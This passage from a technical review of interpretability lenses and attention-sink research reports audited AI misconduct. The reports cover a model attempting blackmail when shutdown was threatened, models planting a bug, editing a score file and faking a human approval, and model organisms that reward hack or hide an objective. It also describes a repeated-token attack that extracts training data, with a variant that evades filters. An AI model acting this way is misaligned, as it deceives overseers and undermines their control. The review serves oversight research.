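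In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, Nanda explains why later positions matter. In the earlier example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", a few tokens before it has to predict the word. Nudging the state at "Jordan" towards basketball raises the logit for "basketball" at "of", and the J-lens counts that effect. When the Anthropic team restricted the Jacobian to a single position, the lens did only slightly better than the logit lens on their tests. Nanda concludes that the J-lens's gain over the logit lens comes from counting later tokens, although the team still found the restricted version more readable in earlier layers.

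In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that most of the Jacobian's energy (its squared size) comes from short distances and a few positions. Building on this analysis, they propose a simple change to the lens that makes it better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then name its colour, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" until about 58%. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they knew in advance. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a large lead on four.

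Fitted maps pick up concepts that only later layers would compute. Nanda explains that a very small nudge avoids this because it leaves the later nonlinear steps unchanged, so the later layers pass the concept along without computing what follows from it.

### J-space as working memory

Each token's J-lens vector is the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so we could write almost any state as a combination of these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a state is the closest such combination. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part never accounts for more than 10% of the activation variance.

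The researchers argue that this small part works as the model's working memory. If so, swapping one concept in it for another should change the reasoning that follows. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the state lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model then answered "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

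Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it computes the number. This is evidence that the "spider" swap doesn't change the answer directly through a trace of "8" in the "spider" vector.

The best evidence that the model uses the J-space to produce its answers, and that the J-space isn't just convenient to inspect, comes from a harder test with vectors computed without the lens. The researchers averaged the activations on prompts that imply a concept, such as China, and split the resulting vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically held only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept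 from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

The model can also use information without going through the J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

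In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Even the heaviest version of this ablation hardly affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. But accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries and analogies. Performance on mathematics problems fell far less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, so written reasoning seems able to replace much of what the ablation removed. If future models write down less of their reasoning, overseers will have more reason to read the J-space.

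Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory of this kind and treats the J-space as a useful approximation of it. In the same collection, Dehaene, Naccache and a group of AI consciousness researchers see similarities to conscious access in humans but warn against concluding that the models have experiences.

### The blackmail test

In one audit scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the fragment "black" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the shutdown announcement. Early in the prompt, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

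To find out whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues picked 28 words and fragments, including "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation". They removed the corresponding J-lens directions throughout the middle layers, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model stated that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
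| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In the 13 runs with attempted blackmail, the model treated the shutdown as real. In the large majority of all runs it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong regardless of its own situation. The blackmail rate of about 7% is close to the highest rates in the steering experiments from Sonnet 4.5's system card, which used different directions and scenarios.

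Nanda is hesitant about this result because the ablation may simply stop the model from writing words such as "test", and a model that hasn't written that it is being tested may reason differently. Banning those words from the output might have had much the same effect. Nanda still expects that some of the effect is real, because the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs, including about 52 in which it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 runs would be about 2%. The ablation therefore probably did more than suppress a few words, but banning the words without changing the activations would test this directly.

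A second experiment on the same scenario examined a sparse autoencoder feature that was most active on technical prose, which suggested a label such as "scientific writing". When the researchers read the feature's direction through the J-lens, they got "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With the feature suppressed, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. The J-lens words therefore described the feature better than the texts that activated it.

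### Transcripts from Claude audits

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, another AI system returned invented search results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 left them out of its reply and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. From the reply alone, an auditor might have thought the model was covering up bad news about its developer. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" in the model's activations on the search results, which suggests the model had taken them for a prompt injection. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading, and considers the case strong support for using the lens to come up with hypotheses.

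Gurnee and colleagues also describe four transcripts from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it planted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In the second, it was asked to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing the score. "Manipulation" appeared while it was typing the false figures. In the third, it quietly replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, and the readings included "hiding" and "secret". In the fourth, it had a subagent approve one of its actions and passed this off as a human's approval. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it composed the message.

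An overseer who read the model's actions could have caught at least the planted bug and the edited score without the lens. The lens readings add evidence that the model knew what it was doing and hadn't simply made a mistake. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because the researchers selected and read these cases by hand. Words such as "fake", "hidden" and "secret" are also common in ordinary programming, where test code often contains fake data and configuration files contain secret keys. Nanda doesn't consider these transcripts strong evidence that the lens is useful in practice, and suspects that monitoring for such words would produce many false positives.

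### Models with planted flaws

Two experiments on model organisms provide proper comparisons. The first used MacDiarmid and colleagues' earlier model, which had learned to reward hack on coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to versions saved at four points in training. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and half included a test that the code had to pass. The researchers started each response with "I", applied the lens at that word, and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten tokens in the middle layers.

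| Point in training | Deception words at "I" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training only | Almost none |
| After training on invented documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks | Clearly present |
| After reinforcement learning on coding, where it learned to cheat | Most frequent |
| After safety training, which improved its behaviour in chat but not as a coding agent | Less frequent, but still present |

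One prompt asked only for a function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on, yet the three later versions all gave readings full of deception words. The first version's readings contained words such as "code" and "request", which shows that ordinary coding prompts don't always produce false positives, at least at that position.

The second row of the table is a reason for caution because the words appeared before the model had received any reward for cheating, so they may partly reflect its recent training text. If so, the lens could also flag a model trained on articles condemning reward hacking. But the words were absent on prompts unrelated to coding, so the model was not representing deception all the time. Nanda is unimpressed because he suspects that this kind of broad misalignment has its own strong direction and is easy to detect.

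The other model came from Marks and colleagues. It believed that the reward models used in its training had biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and it catered to them while hiding this from users. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens at the start of its responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". The J-lens showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the misaligned model. Nanda finds the result very impressive because many researchers had needed considerable time to uncover this aim. He adds that narrow training may make a model organism think about its flaw unusually often, and that a real model might be harder to read.

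### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Reading tokens by hand is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried an automatic score for evaluation awareness. The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They computed it at the start of Claude's turns in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 and compared it with labels from natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. The autoencoders had labeled 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. The score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

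As expected, the score also rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look more like real use likewise lowered the average score on all 11 sets of prompts, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

An AUROC of 0.853 is still far too low for raising alarms about something this rare. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 15% of ordinary positions would catch about two thirds of the aware ones. Across 94,000 positions, that would give about 130 correct flags and 14,000 false ones.

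Another weakness of the comparison is that both methods read the same activations and could share the same mistakes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead tested how well readings predict what a model organism does. The researchers fixed the range of layers in advance, so they couldn't improve the figures by picking the best layers afterwards. With Anthropic's word list, the median AUROC was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A longer list raised it to 0.717, though results on one benchmark stayed close to chance. A short list that works on Claude may therefore need rebuilding for each new model. If the lens indicated evaluation awareness that a model hadn't mentioned, Nanda would become moderately more confident that the awareness was there.

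Another test gave the J-lens to an automated investigator running on Opus 4.6, which had to assess 18 claims about the model's thinking in six transcripts. A judge scored its answers and evidence out of ten. With the J-lens, the investigator did about as well as with natural language autoencoders on four transcripts and much worse on two. In one of these two, a user asked for an odd number, but a visible reward function rewarded only even numbers, and the model answered 42. The J-lens showed "reward", but the investigator judged the evidence too weak to say whether the model was pursuing a hidden goal. It scored 4.5, compared with 10.0 using the autoencoders. The comparison favours the autoencoders because the answers treated as correct came from the earlier autoencoder study.

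### What the lens misses

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words the reader has to combine. The readings are also lists without grammar, so an auditor who sees "fake" and "report" can't tell whether the model is classifying a report as fake or preparing to write a fake one.

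Gurnee and colleagues tried to avoid the first problem with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, then turned the model's average state at the end of those passages into a vector. This lens can detect "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and researchers have to choose the vocabulary in advance.

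In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. Either these layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian is too crude to detect what they hold. In later work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), writing in *Circuits Updates*, suggest that the averaging is part of the problem, because some positions produce very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each one, and learns to discard clusters that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

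The most worrying gap for safety is behaviour that doesn't use the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right place, so it must keep track of the length. Yet no numbers appear in the J-lens, and changing the lens's count doesn't move the line break. If someone asks how long the line is, the number appears, and changing it changes the answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become just as automatic with enough practice. A model might then sabotage code without "sabotage" appearing in the J-lens, so a clean reading is weak evidence that a model is safe.

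### Replications and criticism

The method spread quickly, helped by the code and public demonstration that Anthropic released with its summary of the paper. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for eight models. *JLence*, a reproduction on small Qwen and Gemma models that runs on a laptop, compared the Jacobian with the actual effects of small changes and found agreement to within 1–2%. There is therefore little doubt about the method's arithmetic, but it is still unclear how well the readings describe what a model is doing.

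Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from just 25 passages. Swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The results on multilingual prompts and spelling mistakes replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to errors in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, the opposite of what we would expect from a working memory. The questions that Qwen could answer may have been too easy. They often involved pairs such as France and Paris, where a general "Frenchness" could produce both words without a separate reasoning step. Anthropic's timing evidence rules out this explanation for the Claude models, but the same may not hold for every smaller model.

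For ambiguous sentences, including puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, the Qwen lens also showed single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". The Claude papers had not reported this. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or keep to a rhyme. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies do something similar, but that the lens can't show it because they have no single token for it.

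*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested how well the J-lens finds words that Minerva-7B, another open model, represents but does not output. At every depth, the J-lens found more of these words than the logit lens, but only two to four more. Removing the direction for a false answer led to 11 corrections in 25 cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true answer's direction led to none. The figure of 11 is somewhat too high, because it includes an answer that was already right, one that remained false and one that got worse. Removing the false answer's direction also degraded the response in 3 of the 25 cases.

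Nanda expects the J-lens to be about as useful as sparse autoencoders. It covers fewer concepts but takes much less compute: on Qwen3.5-397B, computing a lens from four passages took about an hour on eight GPUs. He would use it early in an investigation to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then test them by other means. He wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in any given investigation, but says almost no interpretability tool does better.

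A reader who commented on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the commentary as Nanda posted it online, objected that the readings are "not yet proven better than word counter". That is the right comparison for monitoring. In the Opus 4.6 transcripts, for example, researchers could check how often suspicious words in the J-lens lead them to misconduct that a search of the model's own text would have missed, and how many innocent sessions they would have to read to find each case.

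## Spectral filters and the signals a vocabulary readout misses

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all produce scores for vocabulary tokens, so they could miss information that a model carries in directions the unembedding matrix barely amplifies, since it would not change the top-ranked tokens. Cancedda looked for such signals in Llama 2 and found them. The model breaks without them, but they serve a different function from the one Cancedda expected.

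### A large signal that barely moves the scores

Suppose a model has three tokens and a residual stream with two entries. The rows of its unembedding matrix are A = (3, 0.01), B = (−3, 0.01) and C = (0, −0.02), and the final state is (0.5, 10). The second entry accounts for more than 99% of the state's squared length. But the matrix has singular values of about 4.24 and 0.024, so it scales the first entry roughly 170 times as strongly as the second.

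Without normalisation, the logits are 1.6, −1.4 and −0.2. Setting the second entry to zero changes them to 1.5, −1.5 and 0, and the probability of A falls only from 82% to 79%.

Real models normalise the state first. Root-mean-square normalisation divides it by

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2 + 10^2}{2}} \approx 7.08$$

This shrinks the first entry from 0.5 to 0.07, and A gets only 41%. If we remove the second entry before normalising, $r$ drops to 0.35, the first entry becomes 1.41, and A gets 99%.

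| Token | No normalisation, full state | No normalisation, second entry removed | Normalised, full state | Normalised, second entry removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 79% | 41% | 99% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 27% | 0% |
| C | 14% | 18% | 32% | 1% |

The second entry lowers the model's confidence without changing how the tokens are ranked, so a list of ranked words would not show its effect. Direct logit attribution would not show it either, because it treats $r$ as a constant.

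*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found neurons that do this in real models. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, and the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop close to zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. A few "entropy neurons" in the last layer write almost exclusively to these directions. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, once letting $r$ vary and once holding it fixed. Letting $r$ vary made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons, so much of the entropy neurons' effect came through normalisation. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B. On repeated text, these neurons make the model less confident, which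 limits the loss when its prediction is wrong.

### Splitting the residual stream into bands

Cancedda calls the method logit spectroscopy. It starts from the SVD of the unembedding matrix, $W_U = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and sorts the input directions in $V$ into 20 equal bands, from the most to the least amplified. The last band, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, is called the dark subspace, after dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. In Llama 2 13B, it contains 256 of the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions.

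The 5% cut-off is a convention, but the spectrum partly supports it. Llama 2 13B has one very large singular value, whose direction mostly reflects how common a token is. The rest decline slowly until a drop at the very end.

If $V_{j:k}$ holds the directions in bands $j$ to $k$ as columns, then a spectral filter that keeps only those bands is

$$\Phi_{j:k} = V_{j:k}V_{j:k}^{\top}$$

Multiplying a state by $\Phi_{1:19}$ removes its dark part, and multiplying by $\Phi_{20:20}$ keeps only that part. In the three-token example, deleting the second entry applied a filter of this kind with two bands.

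The embedding matrix has its own singular directions and its own filters. A second family, $\Psi$, removes only signals that both matrices amplify weakly. Writing $e$ for the embedding and $u$ for the unembedding matrix,

$$\Psi_k h = h - \Phi^{u}_{k+1:20}\,\Phi^{e}_{k+1:20}\,h$$

The filter projects the state onto the weak directions of one matrix, then onto those of the other, and subtracts what is left. A third family keeps the first $k$ bands and the dark band, and removes everything in between:

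$$\Omega_k = \Phi_{1:k} + \Phi_{20:20}$$

Models may put useless output into the dark subspace to keep it from interfering. If so, removing it should hardly change the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token. Cancedda tested this by measuring the loss on 405 short English passages from the web.

In the 13B model, the MLP blocks in layers 0 and 3 (counting from 0) mattered far more than the rest. When Cancedda filtered the output of the layer 3 block, the loss stayed high until the $\Phi$ filter kept the last band, however many others it kept. Filtering the residual stream gave similar results, with even a mild filter just after layer 3 doing considerable damage. Removing signals that were dark to both matrices did more harm than removing random directions until about layers 20 to 25.

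### The huge vector on the first token

The explanation involves attention sinks, which Xiao and colleagues named in 2023 while trying to run models efficiently on long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts that perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out, and that always keeping just four of them fixed the problem.

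Llama 2 models begin every text with the same special token. At that position, the MLP block in layer 3 of the 13B model writes a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the dark subspace. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers erase it. The layer 1 MLP block does the same in the 7B model, and in the 70B model the vector builds up in two steps, at layers 2 and 8.

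A head with little to contribute can put most of its attention on the first token and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Cancedda found that in every head of the Llama 2 models, $W_O W_V$ produces a much smaller vector from the first token's state than from other tokens' states. If a head would add a vector of length 10 when attending only to an ordinary token and 0.1 when attending only to the first, then with 99% of its attention on the first token it adds a vector of length at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2.

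If this account is right, dark signals should matter mainly at the first position. Cancedda tested this by swapping the filtered part of each state with the corresponding part from another passage, at the same layer and position. The first token's state is the same in every passage because no token comes before it, so the swap leaves it intact, while all other positions receive the wrong signal. If those positions depended on their own dark signals, swapping the last band should have been especially damaging, but it wasn't. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, the strong dependence on the last band returned.

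Cancedda first guessed that models use the dark subspace to store global features of a text for later without disturbing the next prediction. The swap experiment counted against this, and Cancedda concluded that the subspace mainly serves attention sinks.

The model still works when an $\Omega$ filter removes many of the directions outside the dark band. Removing a quarter of the directions this way after layer 12 raised the loss of the 13B model from 2.47 to 2.74. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rose from about 11.8 to 15.5, which would be a serious loss of quality in a product. The model's text also stayed coherent when an $\Omega$ filter removed 10% of the directions after layer 3. Given a prompt about bear watching in Alaska, the model went on to discuss how much grizzly bears weigh. With a $\Psi$ filter at the same strength, it produced strings of letters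 and numbers. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain the repetition in that output.

A few later tokens also attract attention from many positions and appear as bright "attention bars" in pictures of the attention weights. By Cancedda's hand-picked thresholds, about 3% of token and layer combinations in the 13B model are attention bars. These tokens have unusually large dark components from about layer 13 onwards, so they might be additional sinks. The February 2024 preprint left the question open because their states did not point in the same direction as the first token's. The final version instead compares the keys, which determine attention, and finds that the bars' keys resemble the first token's. These tokens are therefore probably extra sinks, but Cancedda didn't test whether removing their dark components would make the bars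 disappear.

Cancedda studied only pretrained Llama 2 models, and warns that other models may build their sinks differently or not need them at all.

### How sinks form and how to avoid them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in more detail and identifies the same MLP blocks in the 7B and 13B models. It reports that these blocks act as amplifiers, writing enormous values into a few entries of the stream when a state lines up with one trigger direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every prompt, which pushes it towards the trigger direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary tokens set off the amplifier when placed first, but rarely elsewhere.

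Normalisation then divides the state by its huge size, leaving all but the few enormous entries negligible. All such tokens are therefore nearly identical when they enter the next attention layer, and heads can easily learn to direct spare attention to them. Periods and newlines can also trigger the amplifier, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads. This may explain some of Cancedda's attention bars.

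Sinks don't need the huge vector, however. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with different kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio (how common sinks are) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

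An auditor who looked for sinks by searching for very large activations would find them in the first model but could easily miss them in the third.

Developers can also make sinks unnecessary. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \text{head}(x)_i \odot \text{sigmoid}(W_g x_i)$$

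An idle head can now set its gate close to zero and attend to anything. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Training also became more stable, and scores on a test of long texts rose by more than 10 points. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that a gate has to be there from the start of training, so this doesn't help with existing models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) explains that a gate can also weaken a sink without changing the attention weights, by reducing the sink token's influence on training.

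Researchers still disagree about whether sinks carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, argue that the same attention pattern can come from two computations. In one, the sink token contributes almost nothing, so the head is effectively off. In the other, the token collects information about the whole input and sends it to every position. They found both in vision transformers and could tell them apart by the size of the sink's contribution. Adding gates removed the first kind but led to more of the second.

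Llama 2's first token clearly belongs to the first kind, since its contribution is so small. It also can't carry information about the rest of the prompt, because its state doesn't depend on any later token. Sinks later in the text can carry information about the tokens before them. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent evidence that sinks can encode global information that affects the output. An overseer therefore can't assume that every heavily attended token only absorbs spare attention.

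### The repeated-token failure

Some language models eventually start writing unrelated text when asked to repeat a single word many times. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that such prompts could make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explained the failure by working out how models create attention sinks.

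In Llama 2 7B, the first attention layer identifies the first token indirectly. Its heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so it attends to itself, and its state ends up in a recognisably different region. Two neurons in layer 1 respond to this difference and write the large vector. Cancedda had identified the same layer in this model.

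The test for being first fails on a long run of identical tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 10 words of instructions followed by 1,000 copies of "poem". The instructions get only about 1% of the attention and the copies get the rest, so the head's output is almost what it would be for "poem" alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of repetitions grows, the last copy's representation converges to that of a single token with nothing before it. The sink neurons then fire on the copies too, and the copies draw attention that should go to the instructions.

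They confirmed the neurons' role by switching them off, which shrank the large vectors on both the first token and the repeats. The effect took about 1,000 repetitions to appear in Llama 2 7B and about 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

Knowing the mechanism led to a new attack. Different heads in the first layer handle different groups of tokens, so a sequence of different tokens from one group can also create false sinks. In one example, the fragments "Sch" and "Com" were enough to produce unusually large states. A filter that looks for repeated words would miss such a prompt.

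It also suggested a patch that, while the model reads a prompt, records a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and copies that value to every later position. The first token keeps its sink, and no other token can trigger the neuron. Across five standard benchmarks, the patched Llama 2 7B scored between 0.18 points lower and 0.97 points higher than the original. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, though the patched Mistral 7B scored 0.48 to 1.11 points lower on all five.

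This is a good example of interpretability leading from a failure to its cause and then to a fix. A developer who only watched outputs could have blocked repeated words, but would have had no reason to expect the second attack. The evidence is weaker for the fix than for the explanation. The paper shows examples of patched models behaving properly but gives no success rate, and it doesn't measure how often the new attack works. It also remains unclear how a false sink leads to leaked training data. The researchers found the neurons by looking at which ones wrote the most to the first token, which didn't require SVD, so the case supports studying sinks more than it supports using spectral filters.

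### Dark signals at later positions

Cancedda's original guess may have been partly right. The passages in the swap experiment averaged only about 33 tokens, and the loss on ordinary short text depends little on information from far back. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) used tasks that do require such information, and left the first token untouched throughout.

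In the first task, the model read 64 random tokens and then the same 64 again. Models normally predict the second half almost perfectly by copying. The researchers swapped dark components between sequences across four neighbouring layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero for most starting layers in the first half of the network and somewhat beyond. As a control, they swapped enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to do equal damage on ordinary text, and copying stayed largely intact. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern more weakly.

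The second task used passages containing a false fact, to see whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. For comparison, other questions came with no passage and could be answered only from memory. This time the researchers shuffled the dark components among positions within each text. The table gives the share of cases in which the model preferred the expected answer, with the intervention in layers 20 to 23:

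| Model and task | Unchanged | Dark components shuffled | Middle components shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer in the passage | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities from memory | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer in the passage | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts about cities from memory | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Amplifying the dark components made both models rely more on the passage, at least up to a point, and shrinking them made the models rely on it less. These results are good evidence that dark signals at ordinary positions help a model use its context. Kuleshova and colleagues don't know how, but they suspect that the signals influence which positions attention heads attend to.

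They also built a detector, DarkLens, for answers that contradict or go beyond a source text. It uses the dark share of a state,

$$\text{DMR}(h) = \frac{\lVert \Phi_{20:20}\,h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

though they choose the exact number of dark directions and the layer by testing on a small sample. A low share suggests that the model is ignoring the source. DarkLens combines this with a measure of how much the MLP blocks change the logit-lens reading, as a sign that the model is drawing on memory. Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, usually at or near the top of the methods compared. That is still a weak detector. On one question-answering dataset it scored 0.71 to 0.77, while a baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities scored 0.67 to 0.75. But when the researchers replaced the dark subspace with random or middle directions, the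 dark share's score fell close to chance, so the signal really does come from the dark subspace.

At the last layer, dark directions also matter more for the prediction than their size suggests. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Two measures of a small change in the logits, $\delta\ell$, treat this case very differently:

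$$D = \sum_t (\delta\ell_t)^2, \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\Big(\delta\ell_t - \sum_s p_s\,\delta\ell_s\Big)^2$$

$D$ counts every token in the vocabulary equally. $F$ weights tokens by their probability and approximates how much the prediction changes. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives $D = 0.02$ and $F = 0.005$. The same change to two very unlikely tokens also gives $D = 0.02$, but $F$ is practically zero.

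In ten open models, Xu replaced the dark part of the final state with its average and compared the effect with random changes of the same length. The dark change moved the logits less but changed the prediction several times as much on average. A small share of texts accounts for most of the extra loss. The prediction changes more because the two most likely tokens tend to differ along the dark directions far more than two random tokens do. In the three-token example, the dark direction affected A and B alike, but in these models it often affects which of the leading candidates is predicted.

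Cancedda proposes compressing models by dropping weakly amplified directions that sinks don't use, but keeping the very darkest ones because sinks use them. Xu's result gives a second reason to keep them, since cutting the directions with the smallest singular values from the unembedding matrix raised the loss more than cutting random ones.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) put the method to a more practical use in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They wanted to judge how similar two texts are using vectors extracted from language models, but the vectors pointed too much towards common, uninformative words. Using logit spectroscopy, they traced this to the most and least amplified directions. Filtering out both improved results on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1%.

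### What a monitor that reads only words would miss

In principle, the complete list of logits loses very little, because the normalised state can be calculated from it as long as no singular value is zero. In the three-token example without normalisation, adding the logits for A and B cancels the first entry and leaves 0.02 times the second. The sum is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, so the second entry is 10. If we round the two logits to 2 and −1, the same calculation gives 50. A monitor that keeps only the ten highest-scoring words cannot recover such an entry.

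The state may therefore contain something important even when the word list shows nothing suspicious. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and begins to follow them. The results of Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that the agent could draw on the page partly through directions that barely affect the word list. The monitor might show nothing unusual until a later layer turns the instruction into something close to output. The Jacobian lens may do better because it scores a state by its effects on later output, which can include effects that begin in a dark direction.

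With little extra computation, developers could also record the dark share and overall size of the state at every position and compare them with normal values for that model. A long run of repeated tokens should stand out, since it makes ordinary positions resemble the first one. Periods and newlines would cause some false alarms, and developers would have to measure the normal values again for models with gated attention. Finding out what an unusual signal means takes a method that works on the whole state, such as a probe trained on labelled examples.

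None of these experiments tested whether the dark subspace holds a hidden aim, and there is no evidence so far that it does. The Taboo models, which were trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, would be a good first test case. Researchers could replace the dark components at every position except the first with those from a model trained on a different secret word, then check which word the hints describe.

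## The spectrum of a model's weights and of changes to them

All the lenses described so far use activations, so they can easily miss a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains an unknown phrase. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them without choosing a prompt or running the model.

### Turning a matrix into word lists

Take a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as the output matrix of an MLP block. SVD splits it into input directions $v_i$, output directions $u_i$ and singular values $\sigma_i$. Each output direction is a vector in the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can score it against every token, as the logit lens does with an activation:

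$$\text{scores}(u_i) = W_U\,u_i$$

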